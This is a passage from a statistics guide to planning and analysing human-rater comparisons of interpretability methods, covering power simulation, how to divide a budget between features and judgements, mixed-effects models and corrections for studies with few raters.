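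    drop as many raters as the checks are likely to exclude
    fit the planned model to the remaining answers
    record the estimate, the p-value and any warnings
power = share of repeats with a p-value below 0.05
```

The program must draw new features and new raters in every repeat. If it reused the same features, it would calculate power for a study that draws conclusions only about those features. Some software has a setting that forces the averages in each simulated sample to match the chosen values exactly. Schad, Rabe and Kliegl (2021), in *Power Analyses*, use this setting to check that they have specified the model correctly, but warn that it must be off for the power analysis itself.

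The online tutorial *Simulate data with crossed random factors* works through a design with the same structure as an own-feature comparison. One hundred people classify the emotions on 50 faces, half from their own social group and half from another. The true difference in response time is 50 milliseconds. The standard deviation is 80 milliseconds between faces, 40 between people in the size of that difference, and 200 for the remaining noise.

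The variance formula gives 2 × 80²/25 for the faces, 40²/100 for the people and 2 × 200²/2,500 for the noise. The total is 560, so the standard error is 23.7 and the predicted power is about 55%. The tutorial's simulations gave an average standard error of 23.6 and a power of 53%, so the two methods agree closely when the formula's assumptions hold.

To use the tutorial's code for the running example, a researcher would enter 0.15 for the items, 0.37 for the noise and 0.042 for the person-to-person variation in the difference between methods. The last value is √2 times the rater-by-method standard deviation of 0.03 because it applies to the difference between two methods.

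The same program can check the planned test's false positive rate. When the true difference is set to zero, the test should be significant in about 5% of repeats. In the tutorial, a test that averaged over the faces was significant in 58% of these repeats, so its apparent power of 90% was misleading.

A power estimate from a simulation has sampling error. If the true power is 80%, an estimate from 1,000 repeats will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of it, but one from 100 repeats can be off by 8. Both the tutorial and Kumle and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 repeats.

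### When the formula is not enough

Scores near 100% are one reason to simulate. Suppose that people get 95% of trials right in a two-choice task, where guessing scores 50%. The features' true scores could then have a standard deviation of 0.15 only if one feature in ten were pure guesswork and people understood the other nine perfectly. The variances from the running example therefore do not carry over to this task, and two methods with different averages will have different variances. Many features will also have no wrong answers, because a feature with a true score of 0.95 gets ten out of ten 60% of the time.

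For right-or-wrong answers, many programs take as input the difference between methods in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. A rise from 80% to 85% is 0.35 in log-odds, but a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75. The conversion is only approximate when features and raters vary, because the average score across them differs from the score for an average feature and rater. A researcher can check the conversion by simulating one very large study and seeing whether the two methods' average scores match the intended percentages.

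Unequal workloads are another reason to use a simulation, which can copy any pattern of workloads, including raters who leave halfway through. If volunteers can do as many trials as they like, a few may provide most of the data. Suppose ten of 100 raters give half of the judgements. In a simple average, the raters' leanings then cancel out only as well as they would with 36 equally busy raters. The study would need about 1,120 features per method to detect a difference of 3 points, instead of 749.

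The third case is a very small number of raters. If three raters each judge 200 features from both methods, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 10 points. But with so few raters, the multiplier should be roughly 4.2 instead of 2.8, which raises the smallest detectable difference to about 15 points.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with trials in which a handful of hospitals or other groups switch between two treatments. *Cluster randomized crossover trials with very few clusters but multiple periods* (2026) calls a power calculation "uncorrected" if it relies on the normal distribution and ignores the degrees of freedom. A simulation avoids this problem only if the analysis it runs corrects for the degrees of freedom. Kumle and colleagues count an estimate as significant when it is at least two standard errors from zero, which is fine for their examples with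 dozens of participants but too lenient for three raters.

Simulations can also reveal that the planned model will be hard to fit. In a *singular fit*, the model estimates one of the variances as exactly zero, or a correlation as exactly 1 or −1. This is likely to happen in comparisons of interpretability methods, because the rater-by-method variance is small and hard to estimate. In one example by Schad and colleagues, about 70% of the models had singular fits, and in another, half produced warnings. They suggest changing the design or simplifying the model if more than 1% of fits have such problems, a threshold they admit is not based on evidence. Other researchers think most of these warnings are harmless.

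The answer still depends on the assumed difference and variances, no matter how many times the program runs. Schad and colleagues therefore repeat their simulations for several effect sizes. Kumle and colleagues also run theirs with every effect reduced by 15%, since published effects tend to be too large. They advise against calculating a study's power from its own results, because this only restates the p-value.

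### Software

The online calculator by Judd and colleagues is enough for a simple comparison of two methods. It handles crossed raters and features but, as Kumle and colleagues point out, only one comparison between two conditions. A study that compares three SAE designs, or tests whether the difference between methods depends on the layer, needs a simulation.

Most of the simulation software is for the statistical language R. The best-known package is probably *simr*, by Green and MacLeod (2026), which calculates power for models fitted with lme4, R's standard package for mixed-effects models. It can start from a model fitted to pilot data or from values the researcher chooses. Kumle and colleagues offer a faster package, mixedpower, which can vary the numbers of raters and features together. R's usual installation command does not find mixedpower, so *Power analysis with mixedpower for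 linear mixed models (workshop materials)* (2026) explains how to install it from GitHub.

A newer package with a confusingly similar name, *mixpower* (Litovchenko, 2026), handles right-or-wrong answers, searches for the smallest sufficient sample, and reports how many model fits failed or were singular. Schad and colleagues provide *designr*, which lays out which raters see which features, and a companion function that simulates their answers. *MCPower* also runs outside R, in Python, in a web browser or as a desktop program.

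Ready-made packages work best for standard designs. If a study has blocks of raters, several dictionaries per method and a rule for excluding people, it may be easier to write the simulation from scratch, as Pargent and colleagues recommend for designs that existing software does not cover.

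## Dividing a fixed budget between more features and more judgements per feature

The plans so far gave each feature ten judgements, but the same budget could cover more features with fewer judgements each. The best split depends on how much an extra feature costs compared with an extra judgement, and on how much judgements of the same feature vary compared with the variation between features.

### The best number of judgements per feature

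Suppose that preparing one feature costs F and collecting one judgement costs J. A method with n features and k judgements per feature then costs n × (F + k × J). Leaving the raters aside for now, the variance of its average score is (feature variance + judgement variance/k)/n. Multiplying the cost by the variance removes n:

cost × variance = (F + k × J) × (feature variance + judgement variance/k)

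The k that makes this product smallest gives the lowest variance for any budget. Multiplied out, the product has four terms, and only two of them contain k. One of these, k × J × feature variance, grows with k. The other, F × judgement variance/k, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

k = √[(F/J) × (judgement variance/feature variance)]

If the result is below 1, the best choice is one judgement per feature, since a feature without judgements tells the researcher nothing.

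In the running example, the judgement variance is 6.1 times the feature variance (0.1375/0.0225). If a feature costs as much as a judgement, the best k is √6.1, or about 2.5, and 2 and 3 are almost equally good. Other costs give other answers:

| Cost of a feature, in judgements | Best number of judgements per feature |
|---|---|
| 1/6 or less | 1 |
| 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 5 | 5 or 6 |
| 16 | 10 |
| 150 | 30 |

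The cost of a feature covers work the researcher does once per feature, such as finding its example images, writing an explanation or checking the display for errors. It excludes the time raters spend studying the examples, because each new rater has to study them again. If a program prepares everything, an extra feature costs almost nothing and one judgement per feature is best. At the 16 cents per response that Zimmermann and colleagues paid, ten judgements per feature make sense if a feature costs about $2.60, perhaps five minutes of a research assistant's time, and thirty make sense only if it costs about $24.

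Some explanation methods are expensive compared with judgements. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid between $0.65 and $1.16 per neuron for explanations by MAIA, a system in which a language model runs its own experiments on the neuron. Each judgement cost them $0.004. At those prices, and with the variances of the running example, the best k would be between 30 and 40.

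The number of judgements per feature, k, does not need to be exact. When a feature costs the same as a judgement, five judgements per feature make the study about 10% more expensive than the best k would, though 30 would triple the cost. The best k depends only moderately on the assumed feature variance. At equal costs, it is about 4 if the standard deviation of true scores is 0.10, and a little under 2 if it is 0.20.

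Raters' leanings barely change the result. If each rater does 40 trials, more judgements also mean more raters, so the leanings average out along with the judgement noise. Including the leanings therefore has the same effect as raising the judgement variance from 0.1375 to about 0.156, which raises the best k from 2.5 to 2.6.

### One judgement or thirty

The savings are largest in studies that look for small differences. To detect a difference of 3 points with 200 raters, the running example needs these numbers:

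| Judgements per feature | Features per method | Judgements in total | Total cost if a feature costs 1 judgement | Total cost if a feature costs 16 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,025 | 6,050 | 12,100 | 102,900 |
| 2 | 1,725 | 6,900 | 10,400 | 62,100 |
| 3 | 1,292 | 7,750 | 10,300 | 49,100 |
| 10 | 685 | 13,700 | 15,100 | 35,600 |
| 30 | 512 | 30,700 | 31,700 | 47,100 |

(The total costs are in units of one judgement.)

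With the 30 judgements per unit that Zimmermann and colleagues chose, and 63 raters in total, a study would need about 630 features per method, or 37,700 judgements. With 200 raters, one judgement on each of about 3,000 features per method would also be enough, and would take roughly a sixth of the judgements. At 16 cents per judgement, that would cost about $970 instead of $6,000. Most of the saving comes from collecting fewer judgements per feature, since 200 raters giving 30 judgements per feature would still need to make 30,700 judgements in total. Using only 63 raters would also be impractical, because each would have to do about 600 trials.

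A dictionary may not have 3,000 usable features. Once raters have seen all of them, further judgements have to go to the same features. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows a similar limit in tests of language models on a multiple-choice exam. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the recommended plan was to add new questions first and new wordings of the prompt only after the 200 available questions ran out. A plan that added only questions stopped improving at that point.

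### A study with about 6,000 features

Colin and colleagues favoured more features over more judgements per feature when they compared six vision transformers, a common type of image model. They used 559 images, one from each of the broad classes in the ImageNet collection, and tested the three features that mattered most to a model's decision about each image. This gave 1,677 trials per model for the click task described earlier. Some features were important for several images, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for ViT-B. The average number of trials per feature was therefore 3.1 for CLIP and 1.3 for ViT-B.

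Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people for this task and a second one, in which raters described features in their own words. They analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the checks.

With the variances of the running example and no allowance for differences between raters, 1,677 trials spread in this way could detect a difference of about 4 points between CLIP and ViT-B. The design of Zimmermann and colleagues, with 84 units and 2,520 trials per model, could detect about 7 points. The comparison is rough, because clicks on a heatmap have a different variance from right-or-wrong answers. The click study also gave more trials to features that are important for many images, so an average over trials would effectively depend on fewer features than the study included. And because the researchers selected features for their importance, the results describe the features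 that drive a model's decisions, which may differ from the rest of its dictionary.

### The pilot behind that choice

Colin and colleagues based this choice on their pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons. For each way of using only part of the data, they measured how much the average score varied over 200 draws:

| Data used | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.0291 |
| 30 units | 0.0142 |
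| 60 units | 0.0057 |
| 1 image and 1 trial per unit | 0.0376 |
| 1 image and 3 trials per unit | 0.0278 |
| 10 images and 1 trial per image | 0.0083 |

They concluded that the number of features matters more than the number of repetitions. But the standard deviation for 60 units is too low. Doubling the number of units should divide the standard deviation by 1.4, but here it fell by a factor of 2.5. The figures are consistent with drawing without replacement from the same 80 units. Each draw of 60 then leaves out only 20 units, so the draws overlap heavily and vary less than independent samples would.

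The earlier correction for judging a large part of a dictionary then applies. It multiplies the usual standard error by √(1 − n/80), which is one half for 60 units. If single units have a standard deviation of 0.097, the corrected standard errors for the three sample sizes are 0.029, 0.014 and 0.006, close to the reported values. But a model has thousands of units, and the standard error for a sample from such a large population would be about 0.018 with 30 units and 0.0125 with 60.

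The comparison also doesn't hold the budget fixed. The last three designs appear to keep all 80 units, so one image and three trials per unit give 240 answers, while thirty units with ten trials each give 300. The 300 answers on fewer units gave the steadier average, probably because there were more of them and because three answers about the same image share whatever is easy or hard about it, rather than because depth is better. The pilot was also unlikely to show an advantage for breadth, since judgement noise may explain all the variation between these units.

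The advice is still right even without the pilot, because spreading a fixed number of judgements over more features shrinks the feature term and leaves the others unchanged, as with the block designs. If adding features uses none of the budget, doing so can never make the average less precise. Colin and colleagues make the related point that more trials on the same 80 units only give a better estimate for those 80.

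Other research on averages and rankings mostly agrees. For machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends spending a fixed budget on single judgements of more items. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) found that this also worked better for summaries.

### Studies that favour more raters per item

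Several studies of AI evaluation reach the opposite conclusion. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons of two models that rate texts, for example for toxicity. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as human raters, and model B from a slightly distorted one. They wanted to find how many items, and how many responses per item, a study needs to show that A is closer to the humans.

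When Homan and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average rating of an item and the humans' average, collecting up to 100 responses per item gave stronger evidence than collecting fewer responses on more items. Even with 1,000 items, their simulated studies needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. But when they counted the items on which each model came closer to the humans, more items with fewer responses each worked better.

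Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to answers that fall into categories. They tried up to 500 responses per item and total budgets from 100 to 50,000. One of their measures was *accuracy*, the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the humans' most common answer. Another was *total variation*, which compares the shares of all the answers, so that a 60–40 split counts as different from a 90–10 split. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result, with the best number of responses per item in brackets:

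| Simulated data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two responses per item were best in four of the five cases. In one set of simulations with 2,500 responses in total, the better model had higher accuracy 86% of the time when 2,500 items each got one response, but 23% of the time when ten items each got 250. For total variation, the corresponding figures were 86% and 87%.

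Pandita and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adding responses per item is often the more effective strategy. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), a later summary for a general audience, Korn and Welty tie the choice more closely to the measure. They recommend more items for measuring agreement with the majority and more raters for capturing the range of opinions.

### Why the recommendations differ

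The disagreement is mostly about what the study estimates. A comparison of interpretability methods usually estimates the difference between two averages. If method A's features are on average 5 points more coherent than method B's, the expected difference in raters' answers is 5 points whether each feature has one judgement or 100. A single answer is very noisy, but the noise averages out over many features.

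Noise does not cancel out in the distance between two averages, because a distance can't be negative. Suppose that single ratings of an item follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, and that model A's true average matches the humans' while model B's is off by 0.10. With one rating from the humans and one from each model, the average distance from the humans is 0.451 for A and 0.458 for B, so noise obscures nearly all of B's error. With 100 ratings from each, the distances are 0.045 and 0.102, and the gap between the models is eight times as large. Total variation has the same problem, since a single response puts 100% of the answers in one category.

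Another reason is that both models in these simulations respond to the same items. This is like a shared-feature comparison, where the much smaller feature-by-method variance replaces the feature variance. If that variance is 0.00125, the value used earlier for two explanation methods, and preparing one explanation costs as much as one judgement, the allocation formula gives an optimum of about ten judgements per feature and method.

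Using few items is also safer in the simulations than it would usually be in a real study. A budget of 1,000 responses at 120 per item covers only eight comments, and a budget of 250 at 240 per item covers a single tweet. Such small samples can work here because the simulation distorts model B's answers to every item by the same proportion. If B were better than A on many real items, a study with eight of them could easily pick the wrong model. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that they used no other error models and had not tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

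Even for opinions on individual items, it can be better to label more items than to collect more labels on each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each extra label improves predictions about the items in three collections of emotion labels. The second extra label on an item helped only about a third as much as the first. When the goal was to cover a whole collection, spreading a fixed budget across items did better in all 15 budget settings tested, and significantly so in 14. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise describes the best allocation as depending on the study's objective.

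### What changes when the same raters judge many items

The earlier simulations treated every response as if it came from a different person. But someone who is strict about one comment is usually strict about others, so several responses from one person contain less independent information than the same number from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings and keeping each person's answers together.

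As a result, larger budgets were often needed. For accuracy on the toxicity data, in which the same people rated batches of 20 comments, the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 to 2,500 responses, and one response per comment remained best. For the average distance between the models' and the humans' answers on the same data, the budget rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of responses per comment rose from 9 to 20. For the chatbot conversations, the budget for this distance measure stayed at 1,000, but the best number of responses per item rose from 40 to 100, the highest number tested.

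The result for the chatbot conversations may reflect a need for more raters rather than more judgements per item. All 123 raters judged all 350 conversations, and the resampling kept this structure, so adding a rater always added a response to every item. The same is true in the running example if every rater must judge every feature. With 1,000 judgements per method, the best design would then be about six raters and 160 features per method, because fewer raters would leave too much error from their leanings. In a block design, a researcher can recruit more people and still collect only one or two judgements per feature.

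### Several raters for the same image

The study by Oikarinen and colleagues directly concerns interpretability, but its items are images rather than features. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk read an explanation of a neuron, such as "lizard", and marked which of 15 images contained the concept. The researchers wanted to know how closely the concept's presence matches the neuron's activity across all images, so they had to choose between more images per neuron and more raters per image.

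To test this choice, researchers had nine people label each of 300 images for five neurons with clear concepts. Individual raters were wrong about 13% of the time. The researchers then drew smaller sets of these labels and compared the results with the correct values. For most budgets, the error was smallest with two raters per image when the analysis used only the human labels, and with one when it also used a guess by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.

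A second label helps because most concepts are rare. If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard and raters err 13% of the time, they will correctly mark 87 images as showing a lizard and wrongly mark about 1,290. Choosing images likely to be informative, instead of drawing them at random, helped much more, cutting the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30.

For the main study, the researchers compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two models. They chose two raters for each of 90 images, so each explanation of a neuron received 180 judgements. The test shows how to divide those 180 between images and raters, but not whether fewer judgements per explanation on more neurons would have given a more precise comparison of the methods.

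### When a feature needs several judgements

One judgement per feature is enough to estimate an average over features, but it gives very little information about any one feature. In the running example, real differences between features account for only 14% of the variance in single answers. They account for 62% of the variance in feature scores averaged over ten judgements, and reaching 80% takes about 25. A researcher who wants to find the worst features, or use individual scores to test an automatic measure, needs roughly this many judgements per feature.

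The same is true when counting how many features pass a threshold. Suppose a feature passes if more than half of its judgements are correct. A feature with a true score of 0.80 fails 20% of the time with one judgement, 10% with three, and 2% with nine. A method whose features all have a true score of 0.80 would therefore appear to have about 20% bad features if each had only one judgement.

Measuring agreement between raters requires at least two judgements per feature. Colin and colleagues compared people's descriptions of the same feature, so they could not use single responses as they did for many features in the click task. They chose about 300 features per model, spread evenly from the hardest to the easiest to locate, and collected about three descriptions of each. At least two judgements on some features are also needed to separate feature variance from judgement noise, which helps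 in planning the next study.

Careless raters are often easy to find, even if no two raters judge the same features, when the task has right answers. Someone who guesses on 30 two-choice trials will get about 15 right, compared with about 24 for a typical rater in the running example. Colin and colleagues also included four attention checks and excluded anyone who missed one. "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" ratings have no right answers to check against, so a random clicker may stand out only by disagreeing with other people about the same features.

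Collecting a second judgement on every feature provides some of this information with a small increase in the total number of judgements. In the 3-point study with 200 raters, it raises the total from 6,050 judgements to 6,900 and reduces the number of features to prepare by 43%. If that is still too many judgements, the researcher can collect two or three on each feature in a random subset and one on each of the rest.

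## Analysing the judgements

The analysis starts from a table with one row per judgement, which records the answer, the rater, the feature and the method. Averaging the answers for each method gives two scores, but the standard error of their difference is harder to calculate because answers by the same rater or about the same feature are not independent. A mixed-effects model accounts for both kinds of dependence if its terms match the study design.

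### A model for right-or-wrong answers

A *logistic* mixed-effects model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer. For an own-feature comparison in which every rater judges both methods, the model is

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁ × M + u + v × M + w

where M is +0.5 for method A and −0.5 for method B. The terms are:

- b₀, the overall level of performance
- b₁, the difference between A and B, which is the result of the study
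- u, the *rater intercept*, or how good this rater is in general
- v, the *rater-by-method slope*, or how much this rater's gap between A and B differs from the average gap
- w, the *feature intercept*, or how easy this feature is compared with others from the same method

The model treats u, v and w as random draws from bell curves and estimates the width of each curve. *Using Mixed Effect Models to Analyze Acceptability Rating Data in Linguistics* (Bross, 2019) explains intercepts and slopes with two people who rate two sentences from 1 to 7. If one person gives 2 and 7 and the other gives 1 and 6, the lines through their ratings are parallel and only the intercepts differ. If the second person gives 1 and 4 instead, the slopes differ too.

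An own-feature comparison has no feature-by-method slope, because each feature belongs to one method and no data could show how its score would change under the other. A shared-feature comparison needs this slope, since A may explain some features better and B others. In the notation of R's lme4 package, the two models are:

```
own features:     correct ~ method + (1 + method | rater) + (1 | feature)
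shared features:  correct ~ method + (1 + method | rater) + (1 + method | feature)
```

Barr and colleagues give a general rule for other designs. The model needs an intercept for raters or features if each has more than one observation, and a slope if each has more than one observation under each method. It therefore needs no rater slope if each rater sees only one method, and no feature intercept if each feature has only one judgement. If raters do several trials on the same feature, the model also needs an intercept for each combination of rater and feature.

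In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) compared three ways of highlighting the pixels that matter to an image classifier. Their design calls for the shared version because all 62 raters saw the same ten faces under all three methods. Raters judged whether each face looked angry or happy. Each face appeared in ten steps, each revealing more pixels, so the study collected 18,600 answers, but the face-by-method slope is estimated from only ten faces. Each sequence of ten answers also needs its own intercept, because someone who recognises the expression at one step will usually recognise it at the next.

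If feature 12 from A and feature 12 from B have the same label, the program mistakenly treats them as one shared feature and gives no error message.

### Reading the result in points

Suppose that 100 raters judge 241 features per method, with ten judgements per feature, and that A is truly better by 5 points. With the variances of the running example, and a standard deviation of 0.05 for general skill, the output would look roughly like this:

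| Term | Estimate in log-odds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept (b₀) | 1.70 | A typical rater gets 85% right on a typical feature |
| Method (b₁) | 0.37, standard error 0.13 | A is better |
| Feature intercept, standard deviation | 1.05 | Features differ a lot |
| Rater intercept, standard deviation | 0.37 | Raters differ moderately in skill |
| Rater-by-method slope, standard deviation | 0.31 | Raters differ moderately in their leanings |

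The 85% is higher than the average score of 80% because a tail of difficult features pulls the average down. To get the difference in percentage points, the researcher averages each method's predicted share correct over the estimated spread of features and raters, then subtracts one average from the other. This gives 82.5% for A and 77.5% for B, a difference of 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 8.5 points.

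This calculation assumes that A's features vary as much as B's. If they don't, b₁ can differ from zero even when the average scores are equal, because b₁ compares typical features. The researcher can let the model estimate a separate feature variance for each method and then compare the averages.

Barr and colleagues recommend getting a p-value from a *likelihood-ratio test*, which compares how well the model fits with and without b₁. Both versions must keep the same random effects, including the slopes for method.

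### A model for "Yes", "Maybe" and "No"

An *ordinal* model places each judgement on a hidden scale of interpretability and estimates two thresholds that divide it into the three answers. If s is the sum b₁ × M + u + v × M + w from the logistic model, then

log-odds of "No" = t₁ − s

log-odds of "No" or "Maybe" = t₂ − s

The rater intercept now measures generosity instead of skill. Suppose that the thresholds t₁ and t₂ are −1 and 1, and that "No", "Maybe" and "Yes" count as 0, 1 and 2. When s is 0, the model predicts 27% "No", 46% "Maybe" and 27% "Yes", for an average of 1.00. When s is 0.4, it predicts 20%, 45% and 35%, for an average of 1.16. The shift of 0.4 therefore raises the average by about 0.16 points.

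The model assumes that a better method shifts both thresholds by the same amount. It fits poorly if method A produces both more "Yes" and more "No" answers than method B, or if some raters never use "Maybe".

Bross argues that an ordinary linear model usually works well for ratings too, and its coefficients are already in points. With only three possible answers, it makes sense to run both models and check that they agree.

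### What happens when the analysis ignores raters

Steen and Markert fitted an ordinal model of this kind to ratings of text summaries. They had also surveyed 58 papers that used people to compare a new summarisation system with others. More than half of the papers reported no statistical test, and the rest mostly used t-tests and analyses of variance that treated every judgement as independent.

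To measure the consequences, they collected ratings of summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had five summaries, four by different systems and one reference summary. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five and had three people judge all 25 summaries in each block. They collected 1,500 judgements of coherence from 60 annotators, and another 1,500 judgements of repetitiveness. The model had intercepts and slopes for both annotators and articles, so annotators could differ in how strict they were and in which system they preferred.

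Steen and Markert then used the fitted model to simulate studies in which all systems were equally good, with 100 articles and three judgements per summary. When the same three annotators judged every summary, ordinary tests found a significant difference in about 40% of the studies, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged only one article and the researchers averaged the judgements for each article.

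These rates depend on how much annotators differed in which systems they preferred. An interpretability study in which three raters answer "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" may be close to the worst case in these simulations.

The simulations also supported the earlier advice to collect one judgement per item. At the same cost, assigning each annotator different articles always gave more power than having several annotators judge the same summaries, especially in small studies. Low agreement about individual summaries was not a serious problem. Agreement was only 0.18 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the systems' average scores from two random halves of the data still correlated at 0.91 to 0.98.

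### Which slopes to include

A model with intercepts for raters and features can still give the wrong standard error if it leaves out the slopes. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 participants and 24 items in which the two conditions did not differ. These are the shares of false positives:

| Analysis | Each condition has its own items | Conditions share items |
|---|---|---|
| By-participant test | 34% | 14% |
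| Mixed model, intercepts only | 11% | 50% |
| Mixed model, all slopes the design allows | 6% | 6% |

A model with only random intercepts does worst when the methods share items. General differences between participants and between items then cancel out of the comparison, so the remaining error comes mostly from the random slopes and from noise. A model without slopes treats all of this error as noise, so it appears to average out over hundreds of answers.

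Barr and colleagues therefore recommend the *maximal model*, which includes every random slope the design allows. They oppose dropping slopes that are not statistically significant, because small studies often fail to detect real ones.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object that the maximal model can reduce power unnecessarily. They simulated studies in which 50 participants responded to 20 items in both conditions, with a true effect of 25 milliseconds and no variation in slopes. The maximal model detected the effect in 36% of studies, while the model with only random intercepts detected it in 46%. When there was no effect, the maximal model gave a false positive in only 3% of studies, so it was more conservative than necessary.

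Matuschek and colleagues propose starting with the maximal model and removing one term at a time, as long as the fit does not get clearly worse. They use a lenient threshold of p = 0.2, so a term stays even if the evidence for it is weak. In their simulations, this procedure increased power when the slopes varied little, and almost always kept the maximal model when the slopes varied a lot. The false positive rate stayed close to the highest they had seen for the maximal model, slightly above 5%.

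The two groups agree that large slope variances belong in the model, but disagree about those too small to detect reliably. For an own-feature comparison, they disagree only about the rater-by-method slope, since the feature intercept has to stay. Removing the slope gains little when there are many raters. When there are few, the data can hardly show whether the slope is needed, and leaving it out is riskiest. In the earlier example, with three raters and 100 features per method, ignoring the raters' leanings gave false positives 10% to 25% of the time. A researcher should therefore keep the slope.

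The case for simpler models is stronger for shared features, because the disputed terms then include the feature-by-method slope and including them can lose more power. Barr and colleagues also tested only continuous measurements, such as response times, and concede that selecting terms may be easier to justify for right-or-wrong answers. Whichever approach researchers prefer, they should fix the rule before seeing the data, so that they aren't tempted to keep whichever model makes the difference significant.

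### When the model does not converge

The program finds its estimates by trial and error, and sometimes it stops without a stable solution. This happens more often with right-or-wrong answers, which carry less information than continuous measurements, and with scores near 100%. Barr and colleagues suggest simplifying the model in an order that protects the test of the method difference:

1. Look for mistakes in the data or the formula, code the methods as +0.5 and −0.5, and allow the program more attempts. Check whether a few raters have very few answers for one method, since excluding them may solve the problem.
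2. Remove the correlation between rater intercepts and slopes. In the simulations with separate items, this left the false positive rate at about 6%.
3. Remove the rater intercept but keep the slope. The rate was then between 6% and 7%.

Removing the slope first is a common mistake, because the slope affects the difference between methods, while the rater intercept mostly cancels out. If nothing else works, Barr and colleagues suggest fitting one model with random effects for raters and another with random effects for features, then requiring a significant result in both. This has the same weaknesses as the old rule for F1 and F2. Matuschek and colleagues mention Bayesian software as another option, since maximal models usually converge in it.

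Raters may still lean towards one method when a singular fit puts the rater-by-method variance at zero, so the researcher can add a plausible value for that variance by hand. In the running example, with five raters who each judge 50 features per method, the standard error is 4.5 points if the rater-by-method standard deviation is zero, 4.9 points if it is 0.03 and 5.9 points if it is 0.06.

### Very few raters

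With five raters, the study has only five differences between A and B from which to estimate how much leanings vary. The average uses up one piece of information, which leaves four degrees of freedom. If leanings are the main source of error, a difference has to be 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96:

| Raters | Degrees of freedom | Critical value | False positives if the researcher uses 1.96 |
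|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4.30 | 19% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.78 | 12% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.26 | 8% |
| 20 | 19 | 2.09 | 6% |

If features contribute much of the error, the correct critical value lies in between, because the study has many more features than raters. In the running example, with five raters and 50 features per method, there are about ten degrees of freedom and the critical value is about 2.2. With more features per method, the critical value rises back towards 2.78.

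Programs for logistic mixed models usually report a z-value, which is correct only for large samples. One solution is to fit a linear mixed model to the answers, coded as 0 and 1, and use the Satterthwaite or Kenward–Roger correction, which estimates the degrees of freedom from the data. This model also gives the difference directly in percentage points. It can predict shares of correct answers above 100% for very easy features, but that matters little for a difference between averages.

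No correction can make three people represent raters in general. Researchers who can't recruit more can treat the raters as fixed and say that the result holds for these three people.

### Averaging and resampling

A researcher who doesn't want to fit a mixed model can use the by-feature test, an ordinary t-test on the features' average scores. It ignores raters' leanings, which is reasonable when there are many raters. With the earlier example's 100 raters and 241 features per method, its false positive rate would be 5.7%.

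Steen and Markert recommend averaging over whole blocks instead. If no rater or feature appears in more than one block, each block provides an independent difference between A and B, and a t-test on these differences accounts for both raters and features. The 5-point study with 12 blocks described earlier would have 12 differences and 11 degrees of freedom. Its power would be about 72% instead of 80%, so this analysis loses some power when there are few blocks. The blocks must also be planned from the start, because volunteers who judge as many features as they like don't form separate blocks.

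The t-test assumes that the block differences roughly follow a bell curve. Steen and Markert also used a randomisation test, which does not need this assumption. For two methods, the test randomly swaps the labels A and B within blocks, thousands of times, and counts how often the relabelled data show a difference at least as large as the one in the original data. With enough blocks, it had as much power as the ordinal model.

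A *bootstrap* estimates the standard error by resampling the data. The researcher randomly draws raters from the study, with replacement, and does the same for each method's features, then recalculates the difference between A and B from the judgements those raters made of those features. After many repeats, the standard deviation of these differences is the estimate. Zimmermann and colleagues bootstrapped the average scores of units, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of units but not fully the choice of raters.

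A bootstrap that resamples both raters and features assumes only that they are independent samples from their populations, but it overstates judgement noise. When every rater judges every feature, it counts the noise variance three times, because each answer's noise varies with both the draw of raters and the draw of features. For ten raters and 50 features per method, the bootstrap would give a standard error of about 0.052 instead of the correct 0.040. With very few raters, such as five, it also understates how much people vary.

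### A published comparison with features as a sample

Colin and colleagues compared neurons with directions found by non-negative matrix factorisation. They tested about 80 neurons from each of two image models and derived one direction from each neuron. Each participant saw either neurons or directions. They averaged each participant's answers and compared the two groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which treats participants as a sample but the 80 neurons and 80 directions as fixed.

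In the two experiments that controlled for the kinds of objects in the images, people got these shares right:

| Model | Neurons | Directions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 points |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 points |

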